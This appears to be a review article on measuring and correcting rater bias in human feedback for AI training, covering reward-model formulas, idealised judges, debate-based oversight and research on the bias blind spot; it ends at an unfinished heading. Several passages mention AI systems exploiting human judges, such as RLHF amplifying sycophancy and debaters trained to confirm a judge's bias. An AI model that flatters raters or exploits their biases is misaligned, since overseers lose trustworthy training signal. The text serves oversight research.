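# Detecting rater bias in human feedback: solitary rating, discussion among raters and idealised judges

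## Human feedback and what counts as rater bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters, many of them contract workers, compare or score the outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards those they rated highly. If the raters as a group lean towards longer answers, the developer rewards length, whether or not the longer answers are better. A rater bias is a systematic error of this kind, measured against a stated standard. Developers and researchers can look for one by asking raters to examine their own judgement, testing raters one at a time, having them argue with each other, or showing them opposing AI-written arguments. How well these methods work depends on what counts as a bias and how it passes from ratings into a model.

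### From a comparison to a trained model

The RLHF Book, a textbook by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, breaks the method into three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow users' requests. Raters then compare outputs, and the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives a single score to an output for a given prompt. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its outputs score well, usually with a penalty for changing too much.

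A rater sees a prompt and two outputs and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that developers have reduced even finer scales to a single bit before training. This bit, the preference label, records only whether A or B was preferred. The label is relative, so if both outputs are wrong, it marks the less wrong one.

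Critiques carry more information than labels. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, covers numerical scores, rankings and comments in ordinary language, such as a rater's complaint that a summary "misses the ethical concerns" in the original. A developer can have a language model rewrite the summary to address the complaint, then train on the result. A critique also gives a reason that someone else can check. A developer who has only the label cannot know whether the rater chose an output for its accuracy or for its bullet points.

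### A choice model with a bias term

Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each output a quality score q and makes the probability that A is preferred to B depend only on the difference between their scores: P(A preferred) = σ(qA − qB). The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The model therefore treats every label as a noisy but unbiased measurement of the difference in quality.

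Allowing for bias takes one more term:

P(A preferred) = σ(qA − qB + b·d)

Here d is the difference between the two outputs in a feature that should not affect the judgement, such as length, and b is how strongly the rater favours that feature. If the outputs are equal in quality and b·d is 0.5, the favoured output wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of the comparisons, whereas an unbiased rater would split them evenly. The other output would have to be better by half a unit of quality to win half the time. Someone looking through a few dozen labels could easily attribute a 62–38 split to chance.

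In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) use the same model with a separate b for each rater, and they prove that votes alone cannot determine how biased the raters are overall. Suppose raters choose the longer output 62% of the time. The outputs could be equally good and b·d could be 0.5, or b could be zero and the longer outputs could be better by 0.5. Both explanations fit the labels equally well. In general, one can add a constant to the quality of every output that has the feature, subtract the same constant from every rater's bias, and leave all the predicted votes unchanged. The labels do determine how raters differ from one another, provided that overlapping comparisons link them. One can therefore identify a rater who favours length more than the others do, but cannot distinguish a pool of raters who all favour it equally from a pool of good judges. Finding the constant requires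 information from outside the labels, and Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from raters already known to be unbiased.

They also traced a bias into a trained model. Sixty simulated raters voted on answers that ended with a signature, and the researchers gave these raters a lean of about 1.0, in the units of the formula, towards first names coded as women's. The smaller of their two main models signed with such names half the time before training and 96% of the time afterwards, although a lean of that size wins only about seven votes in ten between equal answers. (The training method was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which skips the separate reward model but keeps the same formula.) The last step of training amplifies the bias. If the reward for a feature is too high by c, and the penalty for drifting has strength β, the ideal end point of training multiplies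 the odds of an output with the feature by e^(c/β). For example, if c is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the factor is about 148, so a feature that raters favour 62% of the time would go from appearing in half of the model's outputs to appearing in 99% of them.

Real training can stop well short of that end point, and it does not amplify every bias equally. The human raters in a second dataset favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as they favoured longer answers. Training on their labels made the model's answers much longer but barely changed how often it used Markdown.

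### Bias, noise and disagreement

An odd label can be noise rather than bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who had scored the same trivial exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. These swings are noise because nothing in the greeting could justify them, and they ought to cancel out over many ratings.

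A bias skews judgments in the same direction each time. Lambert's example is prefix bias, in which the opening of an output has too much influence on the verdict. A rater who judges outputs by only their first two lines will keep making the same kind of mistake.

Raters can disagree legitimately, without any of them making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants ideas for a video game where the goal is to overthrow the US government. One output refused, the other offered ideas, and the raters disagreed about which was better. A rater who worries about misuse and one who cares about creative freedom can both read the outputs carefully and still disagree. In two datasets where several people had judged each pair of outputs, Zhang and colleagues found conflicting preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs, and more than three-quarters of the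 conflicts involved things like the preferred level of detail or an ambiguous request. A developer who trains on the majority label treats the minority as mistaken in every one of these conflicts. Later users of the data often cannot undo this because, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out, major public preference datasets contain either one rater's label per item or one consensus label.

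Whether a preference counts as bias can depend on the standard the rater is supposed to apply. Two readers who prefer answers of different lengths differ in taste, but a rater told to judge only accuracy is biased if they score an answer higher for being longer. A claim of bias therefore means little without a stated standard. Ferrara and colleagues treat the choice of standard as a normative one that no number of labels can settle.

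Noise and bias can also occur together. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and dropping the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent raters therefore tended to be more permissive, and collecting more of the same ratings would not have averaged out this tendency. These results do not establish that the more consistent raters were more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

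### Why averaging leaves a shared bias in place

Pooling many judgements, the usual remedy for unreliable ones, reduces random error but not a bias that all the raters share. Suppose each rater's score for an output contains an individual error with a standard deviation of 1, and every rater also scores the output 0.5 too high because it is long. Averaging the scores of a hundred independent raters reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 1/√100, or 0.1, but leaves the bias at 0.5. The usual 95% interval around the average then runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 above the true value, and so excludes it. Adding another nine hundred raters would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

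Majority voting amplifies a bias that raters share. In the earlier example of two equally good outputs, a shared bias gives one output 62% of individual votes. That output wins the majority 72% of the time with five raters and more than 99% of the time with 101. A slight lean in each rater thus becomes a near-unanimous record of a difference in quality that does not exist.

Averaging reduces biases that vary from rater to rater, but only to the extent that the raters are independent. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a panel of k raters is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent raters, where ρ is the correlation between their biases. If twelve raters have such similar training that ρ is 0.9, averaging their ratings reduces bias only about as much as using 1.1 independent raters would, although it reduces noise to 0.29 of a single rater's.

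Pooling ratings still helps. Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, counts a crowd as wise if its aggregate has a smaller expected squared error than a member drawn at random. The hundred biased raters easily pass that test, at 0.26 for the aggregate against 1.25 for a random member. Almost all of the 0.26, however, is bias. Methods that reconcile raters who disagree also leave most of a shared bias in place, because it creates no disagreement between groups. Ferrara and colleagues tried one that gives extra weight to whichever group of raters the model serves worst, and it removed between 4% and 18% of the shift that their planted biases had caused.

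### The biases most relevant to feedback

Five biases matter most here. Raters tend to choose the longer of two outputs, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF turns a slight preference for length in the labels into a large one in the model. An assertive tone can lead raters to prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists as confidence bias. Confirmation bias leads raters to favour outputs that agree with what they already believe, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a form of it in which raters reward agreement with whatever view the prompt expresses, on either side of a debate. Raters can also defer to an AI assistant, accepting its verdict without enough checking; *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, pairs this with the opposite fault of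 ignoring good assistance. Finally, a rater's own state, such as fatigue or distress, may change what they reward.

The last of these has the least evidence behind it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, present it as a hypothesis and propose a way to test it. They suggest that people who work for long periods under strain may come to prefer outputs that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of all labels come from raters in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting output, the preference of the whole pool shifts by 0.2 × 0.15, or three percentage points, however many raters the developer hires. If raters at one vendor share the same conditions, their labels also provide less information than the same number of independent labels would. For example, a thousand raters in clusters of 200,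 with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

All these figures are illustrative. The documented strain is mostly among content moderators and safety labellers, and nobody has shown that it changed the preference labels behind any particular model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for prompt topic, model version and rating instructions. Their most direct prediction is that raters increasingly prefer comforting outputs as their cumulative exposure to distressing content grows, but testing it requires records that only companies and their vendors hold.

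### The question for practice

UK AISI treats the practical problem, under the heading "systematic human error", as one of designing a procedure that turns the judgements of raters with known failings into a good training signal. Its list of sub-problems draws on a 2019 essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. One is whether letting people "discuss their preferences before assigning a rating" improves alignment. Two others concern procedures that need no discussion. A developer might give less weight to choices a rater felt unsure of, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. A developer might also pool the judgements of several raters, with or without such weights.

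By the arithmetic above, pooling ratings reduces noise but not a bias that the raters share. Weighting ratings by confidence helps when more confident raters are more often right. It could do harm when the same thing makes raters both wrong and confident, as an assertive tone might, because the mistaken labels would then count for more. Discussion can give raters reasons they had not thought of, so it might reduce a bias that the whole pool shares, but it might also spread one. The agenda notes that discussion can have outsize effects on collective accuracy but does not assume that it will help here. Psychologists have studied distorted judgement for decades, but Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied the results to the evaluation of open-ended text.

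"Improve alignment" is also a demanding test. A discussion may correct a label without anyone noticing the bias that caused the error. It may also expose the bias without improving the trained model, if the developer changes too few labels or none. An experiment that measures whether discussion corrects labels, exposes bias or improves the model has not measured the other two. Judging any of these outcomes requires a standard for the right rating. The agenda gets this standard by assuming that every output has a true quality that someone could in principle know, even if no rater can see it at the time.

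## The idealised judge and other standards for measuring bias

Even if every output has a true quality, investigators still need a way to find it. In practice they compare a rater's judgement with a known answer, an expert's verdict, the same rater's verdict after longer thought, or the verdict on a copy of the item with one irrelevant feature changed. Researchers also appeal to an idealised judge, an imagined rater with the knowledge, time and freedom from bias that real raters lack. The choice of standard matters because investigators can miss a bias with one that would be obvious with another.

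### Known answers and expert verdicts

When the investigator knows the right answers, a bias appears as a pattern in the rater's errors. Suppose a rater compares right and wrong solutions to arithmetic problems, and picks the wrong one 30% of the time when it is longer but only 10% when it is shorter. If the problems are otherwise alike, the gap reveals a preference for longer solutions. A pool of raters who all have that preference will show the same gap, so known answers provide the outside information that preference labels lack.

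Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. But they note that developers most need human judgement where no other source of truth exists, since they would train directly on such a source if they had one. Raters who do well on checkable mathematics may do badly on questions about research strategy.

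Good test questions are also hard to write, because the false answer has to be plausible and the judge needs a fact to check. In one prototype, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which animal it showed. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and the single pixel that each revealed at the end. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result because a judge could catch a human liar by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and that trick might not work on an AI system.

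Raters can also be compared with experts on questions that have no proven answer. Irving and Askell treat an answer that experts agree on as close enough to the truth for an experiment. The comparison detects errors caused by ignorance, but it takes up experts' time and misses any bias the experts share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of moral problems swayed professional philosophers, and expertise on the topic did not reduce the effect.

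A rater may also disagree with an expert because of a mistake other than bias. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between two experts in theoretical computer science, one of whom was lying. The layperson judging the debate believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. An investigator who saw only the verdict could have wrongly attributed it to a tendency to believe confident liars.

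### The same rater with more time

An investigator can also give raters an item again, with more time to think, and see whether they change their minds. This catches mistakes made in haste. For example, a rater who judged two answers by their opening lines may reverse the verdict after reading the rest. The method misses any bias that survives reflection, and in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, reflection reduced the effects of order and framing no more than expertise did. A changed verdict is also not always better, since thinking longer can lead people to abandon a right answer.

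The main drawback of giving raters extra time is that they produce fewer labels, and UK AISI asks whether the extra time helps or hurts once that lost training data is counted. Suppose a rater can give four quick scores or one slow score in the same time. Quick scores are 0.3 too high on average and slow ones 0.1 too high, and both have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores come from independent raters, the average of four quick scores has an expected squared error of 0.3² + 1/4, or 0.34, compared with 1.01 for one slow score. With 400 quick scores or 100 slow ones for the same output, the figures are about 0.09 and 0.02. In this example, slow scoring becomes the better choice once there is time for about ten slow scores per output. A developer who collects a single label for each item would do better with quick scores.

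### A test that needs no right answer

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in reply to real job advertisements, randomly giving each one a name that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. Irving and Askell use this experiment to show that a partial standard can be enough to detect bias. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the decision should not depend on the name.

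The same logic applies to altered pairs, two versions of an output that differ only in a feature that should not affect the judgement. Both versions have the same quality, so only the bias term in the earlier formula can move the expected split away from 50–50. Altered pairs reveal a bias shared by every rater as clearly as a bias held by only one. The labels are cheap, but an investigator needs about 130 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a 62–38 split at the usual 5% significance level.

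An irrelevance test covers only the features that someone thought to vary, and people have to agree that those features are irrelevant. Agreeing is easy for a name on a résumé but harder for the length of an answer, because extra sentences usually add content. The test also misses errors that affect both versions equally, so a rater who overrates two equally false answers by the same amount passes. It can show that names influenced a group of employers, but not which rejections the names caused. Finally, Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers did not know they were in an experiment, whereas a rater who sees two nearly identical answers side by side may guess what the investigator is looking for.

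### The idealised judge

Irving and Askell say a direct answer can be wrong because people have cognitive and ethical biases, because they may lack specialist knowledge, or because some questions take more thought than anyone can give them. Their standard is the answer a person would give if these limits were removed. Someone would point out the person's biases in a way that helped the person avoid them, and the person would have all the knowledge in the world and as long as they liked to think.

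Comparing raters with this judge would in principle expose every error the other methods miss, but nobody can make the comparison. The idealised judge is still useful for defining what the practical standards approximate. An expert has some of the knowledge that ordinary raters lack, a slower rater has some of the time they lack, and an altered pair exposes one bias that the idealised judge would have corrected.

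Even an idealised judge may need to belong to a particular community. In Irving and Askell's example, a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. The correct return may be at least half in one community and something else in another. Asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, rather than how much most trustees do return, could reveal the local norm.

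### Where the idea comes from

Irving and Askell call their standard "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), published two decades before he made the term famous, describes a more modest standard, the competent moral judge. This judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case and can imagine each side's interests as if they were the judge's own. The judge also tries to recognise and allow for their own "emotional, intellectual, and moral predilections", without assuming they will fully succeed.

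Rawls then selected which of these people's judgements to trust. Among other things, the judge must not stand to gain from the verdict or suffer for it, must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must also have reached the same verdict on similar cases. A rater whose pay depends on agreeing with the majority would fail the condition about gain. Requiring agreement screens out noise and individual quirks, but not a bias that all the judges share.

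Rawls insisted on defining a judge's competence without reference to the judge's verdicts. He wanted to support moral principles by showing that competent judges apply them intuitively, and this argument would be circular if judges counted as competent because they accepted those principles. Choosing "unbiased" raters because they give the answers the investigator expected is circular in the same way.

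In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Rawls shifted his focus from the judge to the process of judging. A person starts with considered judgements about cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems weaker until the two agree. In the "wide" version the person also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them. For example, a rater who believes that length should not count might find that they favour longer answers. They could revise their verdicts, or they could revise the principle if they decide that the longer answers were better for a reason it didn't cover.

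A second tradition defines the judge by fixed traits. According to ideal-observer theories, as the philosopher Jason Kawall describes them, an action is right *because* an ideal observer would approve of it. Philosophers have read David Hume and Adam Smith as holding such a theory, and the best-known modern version is Roderick Firth's, from 1952. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. The unlimited knowledge in Irving and Askell's standard is closer to that of Firth's observer than to that of Rawls's competent judge, who needs to know only the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows.

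Whether an idealised judge detects the right answer or determines it makes little difference for factual questions, because the answer depends on the facts. It matters more for questions of value, because if two idealised judges disagree, someone who thinks the judge determines the answer has no further standard to appeal to.

### Whether people have a corrected view to find

The standard assumes that a person would have a definite view once their errors were removed. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing the errors may not leave a settled opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related worry that one person could reach different equilibria at different times, or fit their principles and judgements together in several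 equally good ways.

Different people may also reach different conclusions. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this by computer simulation. Each simulated agent began with a set of commitments, the sentences it accepted, and alternately adjusted its theory and its commitments to raise a score. The score gave a weight of 0.55 to the fit between theory and commitments, 0.35 to how much a simple theory could explain, and 0.10 to staying close to the initial commitments. In a worked example, an agent began by accepting that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. It then adopted the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, and so reversed its verdict. Across 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two starting positions for each, the process increased agreement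 but did not always lead to a single end point.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) reports a more pessimistic result from a different model. Its agents met cases one at a time. When a case clashed with a principle, an agent could ignore its intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more tolerant of exceptions. Each agent reached its own equilibrium, but agents tended to drift apart, sometimes even from the same starting point. Shared intuitions and shared ways of resolving conflicts reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. The agents in both models reasoned alone, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement partly by talking. Neither study observed people, so they show that divergence is possible but not how often it would happen among raters.

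In reply, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, suggests tracing two people's reasoning back to where it split and asking whether either of them made a worse choice there. If neither did, both views may be justified, but this limited pluralism does not imply that every view is justified. Irving and Askell likewise expect some disagreement to remain after ideal reflection, and they want an AI system to recognise it and either choose an action that is reasonable on both views or wait. This suggests calling a judgement biased only if every defensible end point of reflection counts against it. Favouring a white-sounding name would meet that condition, but preferring a cautious answer to a bold one often would not.

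Nobody can consult the idealised judge, so someone has to build an approximation, and the builder has biases too. Anyone who points out a rater's biases must first decide what counts as a bias. Rawls saw a version of this danger in ideologies that claim only one race or class can know what is just, and his remedy was to select judges only by traits connected with gaining knowledge. Defenders of reflective equilibrium add that a person using the method can draw on psychological research to compensate for order and framing effects. Both remedies help with biases that someone has already discovered, but neither would reveal a bias that the builders and raters share.

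### Debate as an approximation

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell hope that honesty is the best way to win. Each debater has a reason to supply facts the judge lacks and to point out a bias the opponent is exploiting, so the judge gets some of the information the idealised judge has.

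Debate also saves time by following one line of argument instead of all of them. Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes two weeks, and the Alaska debater has no answer. If the Alaska debater is skilled and chose its strongest objection, the failure of that objection is evidence that its other objections would have failed too.

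In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat such a debate as a substitute for an imagined process that generates every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every branch. The process would be infeasible to run, but they hypothesise that its conclusions would be mostly true, and they want a debate to reach the same ones. Random errors by the judges should average out over training, so their concern is systematic error. They propose checking judges against ground truth in fields like mathematics and testing for known biases elsewhere, but acknowledge that this leaves unknown biases undetected. It is also unclear how small the systematic error would need to be.

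Irving and Askell conjecture that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. A judge who gives up a bias when someone points it out would reach better verdicts. A judge who welcomes anything that confirms the bias would reward debaters for confirming it, and training would then produce debaters who are good at doing so. Majority voting has a similar threshold at 50%. With 101 independent judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

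Irving and Askell describe the conjecture as "only intuition". The threshold could differ from question to question, or there could be a wide middle range where debate neither helps nor hurts much. They did not know which side of the threshold most people are on. Experiments with AI debaters have since measured judges' accuracy, but investigators cannot tell from a verdict alone why a judge was persuaded. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues propose recording each judge's reasons along with the transcript and the evidence. Investigators could then check, for example, whether judges give too much weight to whatever they heard first.

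### Tolerating errors in unknown places

Another approach accepts that judges will make systematic errors and tries to stop those errors from deciding the outcome. If developers know where judges go wrong, they can let debaters block claims of that kind, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers the case where nobody knows which questions judges get wrong. He assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ.

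Irving's protocol lets the sceptical debater, Bob, choose any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the distribution and rewrite the judges' answers to them. If the other debater, Alice, can still win, her argument does not depend on the judges being right about any particular small set of questions. This result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is unsure how much of it holds for realistic ones.

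A serious weakness of the assumption is that it depends on which questions are used to measure ε. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but debaters trained to win could steer every argument towards that 1%. The judges would then satisfy the assumption and still get every debate wrong. Measuring ε on the questions that come up in debates avoids this, but it is still an assumption that judges rarely err on those questions.

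In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε for questions without known answers. He also worried that the answers relevant to one hard question might make up such a tiny fraction of the distribution that Bob could rewrite them all. On verification, Irving replied that larger or more expert teams could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It would set the tolerance according to whether the system still makes progress, without measuring how often judges are wrong.

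In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) penalise arguments that a few wrong judgements could overturn. Suppose a claim is true if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it, and Alice lists two-thirds of them as doing so. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers on her list must be wrong entries, and Bob has about a 96% chance of finding one by checking eleven at random. If she instead lists 50 out of 99, a single wrong entry could overturn the claim, and eleven checks would find that entry only 22% of the time. Bob may therefore object that the argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks one of her supporting claims, the debate moves to that claim, and a human eventually judges a claim simple enough to assess directly.

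In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use the same kind of tolerance to check a single AI system without an opponent. A verifier can spot-check a sample of the human answers if the conclusion would survive a small fraction of them being wrong, but has to check them all if the conclusion depends on every one. They suggest making a task more tolerant of wrong answers by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. Rephrasing could help with a bias that depends on wording, but asking more people would not help with a bias they share. All these guarantees are theorems about idealised debaters and verifiers, and a bias that affected most of the human answers would exceed the error the theorems allow for.

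### Measuring detection and correction

Comparing methods requires separate measures of how well they find bias and how well they correct answers. The *detection rate* is the share of biased judgements that a method flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unbiased judgements that it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 judgements are biased according to the chosen standard. A method with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 80 biased judgements and 90 unbiased ones, so more than half of the judgements it flags would be unbiased.

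For correction, suppose raters answer questions with one right and one wrong option and then get a chance to revise, perhaps after a discussion. Let *a* be their initial accuracy. The harmful-switch rate *h* is the share of right answers they change to wrong ones, and the helpful-switch rate *c* is the share of wrong answers they change to right ones. Then:

final accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

The first term is the share of answers that raters got right and kept, and the second is the share they got wrong and fixed. Revision improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ah, which means that c/h must exceed a/(1 − a). At an initial accuracy of 0.8, c must be more than four times h. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 start out right, and a harmful-switch rate of 5% makes 40 of them wrong. To offset that, raters must fix 40 of the 200 wrong answers, or 20%. If they fix only 15%, accuracy falls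 to 79%, even though they are three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one.

| Initial accuracy | c must exceed | Break-even c when h is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | h | 5% |
| 80% | 4h | 20% |
| 90% | 9h | 45% |
| 95% | 19h | 95% |

Accuracy can also improve while a bias gets worse. Suppose raters mislabel 200 of 1,000 comparisons, with half the errors favouring the longer output and half the shorter. After discussion they mislabel 150, and 140 of those errors favour the longer output. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the errors no longer balance out, and a developer who trained on the revised labels would teach the model to write longer outputs.

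## Asking raters to find their own biases

The simplest way to look for a rater's biases would be to ask the rater. A rater who noticed that an answer's length had swayed them could correct the label immediately, and the developer would not need known answers, experts or altered pairs. Psychologists have tested whether people can notice their own biases, though mostly with students and online volunteers who were judging people, not AI outputs. They found that people accept that a bias exists far more readily than they recognise it in their own judgements.

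### The bias blind spot

The *bias blind spot* is people's tendency to think that biases affect them less than they affect others. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 6.75 for the average American and 5.31 for themselves.

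Stanford students may have been justified in thinking they reason better than most Americans, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap narrowed from 1.44 points to 0.80 but remained significant. Any one of those students could have been right, but the members of a class cannot, on average, be less biased than the class average.

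The students claimed no such advantage for failings that people notice in themselves. They rated themselves slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a job will take, although this difference could have been due to chance. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport found the same pattern with a longer list of biases. The travellers thought they were less susceptible than other travellers to biases that people seldom become aware of, and equally susceptible to the more noticeable ones. However, the less noticeable biases also tended to be more embarrassing, so the survey could not show whether the travellers failed to see these biases in themselves or did not want to see them.

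Most of the biases that matter for human feedback are hard to notice. Someone who underestimates how long a job will take finds out when the deadline passes, but a rater who chooses an answer for its confident tone gets no such correction. Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people either, since the review *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (2023) reports blind spots in medicine, law, investing and human resources.

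### Knowing about a bias and catching it

A rater may know that people favour long answers, and even admit to favouring them too, without being able to identify a single comparison that length decided. Of these, only identifying the comparison lets a developer correct its label. The students in the first survey did admit to biases in general, as their average self-rating was a little above 5, the point labelled "somewhat" on the scale. Pronin and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether people would recognise a bias in a judgement they had just made.

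In one study, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and were asked how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said they had rated themselves too highly, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest. If half of the 91 really were better than average, about 34 of the 79 must have overrated themselves, far more than the 19 who said so.

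The other experiment compared people's ability to see the same bias in themselves and in someone else. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of "social intelligence". The experimenter told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly, then asked both whether the test was valid. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score had the higher opinion of the test. The students in those pairs then read about this self-serving tendency and rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. They rated the influence higher for their partner (4.30 on a seven-point scale) than for themselves (3.57). Most of this difference came from the students with high scores, who thought their partners criticised the test because they had done badly on it. Those with low scores saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partners. The experiment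 was small, and the difference was no longer significant when the question named the bias (a "self-protective" tendency) instead of asking about the score's influence.

People also misjudge how much an AI system has influenced them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with accurate, biased and noisy algorithms, and reported that the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one. But the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. A rater's own account of whether they deferred to an AI assistant may therefore be unreliable.

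### Why people miss their own biases

Pronin (2007) gives two main explanations, besides the wish to think well of oneself, for why people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. The first is that people use different evidence to judge themselves and others. They search their own memory for a biased thought or intention, and if they find none they conclude that they were fair, although bias often works without conscious thought. They judge other people by behaviour, because they cannot observe other people's thoughts. An employer may sincerely remember hiring on merit while everyone else can see that every hire was a white man. The second explanation is that people believe they see the world as it is, and so assume that anyone who disagrees with them must be biased.

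If the first explanation is right, a rater who relies on memory to answer "Did I choose this response because it was longer?" is using the wrong evidence, because they will probably remember thinking about how clear or complete the response was. They would learn more by checking how often they have chosen the longer response.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation against two alternatives in experiments with 653 and 404 adults from Canada and the United States. In both experiments, participants rated the average respondent as about half a point more biased than themselves on a seven-point scale.

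Mandel and colleagues rejected the rival explanation that people who claim to be less biased than others really are. Participants with higher scores on a reasoning test did claim a slightly larger advantage over others, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments. But in the second experiment, participants also did tasks that bring out six of the biases, and a larger claimed advantage was associated with less bias on only one task. That task tested the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality colour the rest of an impression. This result also suggests that a developer should not select raters by asking them how impartial they are.

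The evidence for the introspection explanation was weak. An earlier study by Pronin and Kugler found that people mostly look inward when judging themselves and consider how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel and colleagues' participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases. This difference was smaller when they judged themselves, as the explanation predicts, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. The test was awkward, though, because it relied on people to report how they had reached a judgement, which the theory implies they may not know.

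The best-supported explanation was that the questions produce much of the effect. Participants read that people show a certain bias and then rate the average respondent, so they may simply repeat what the researcher told them. The description does not commit them to any view about themselves. As this explanation predicts, about three-quarters of participants in each experiment rated others above the middle of the scale, while only 50% and 62% rated themselves that high. Self-ratings also varied more. Mandel and colleagues also point out that the students in Pronin's first survey thought their parents were no more biased than themselves, perhaps because they knew more about their parents than the general description told them.

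People may still have a real blind spot, which would also lead them to rate others as more biased than themselves. A more direct test would vary what participants read about other people and check whether the gap between the two ratings changed. Until someone runs that test, the surveys are weak evidence of how large the blind spot is.

### Seeing one's own ratings as an algorithm's

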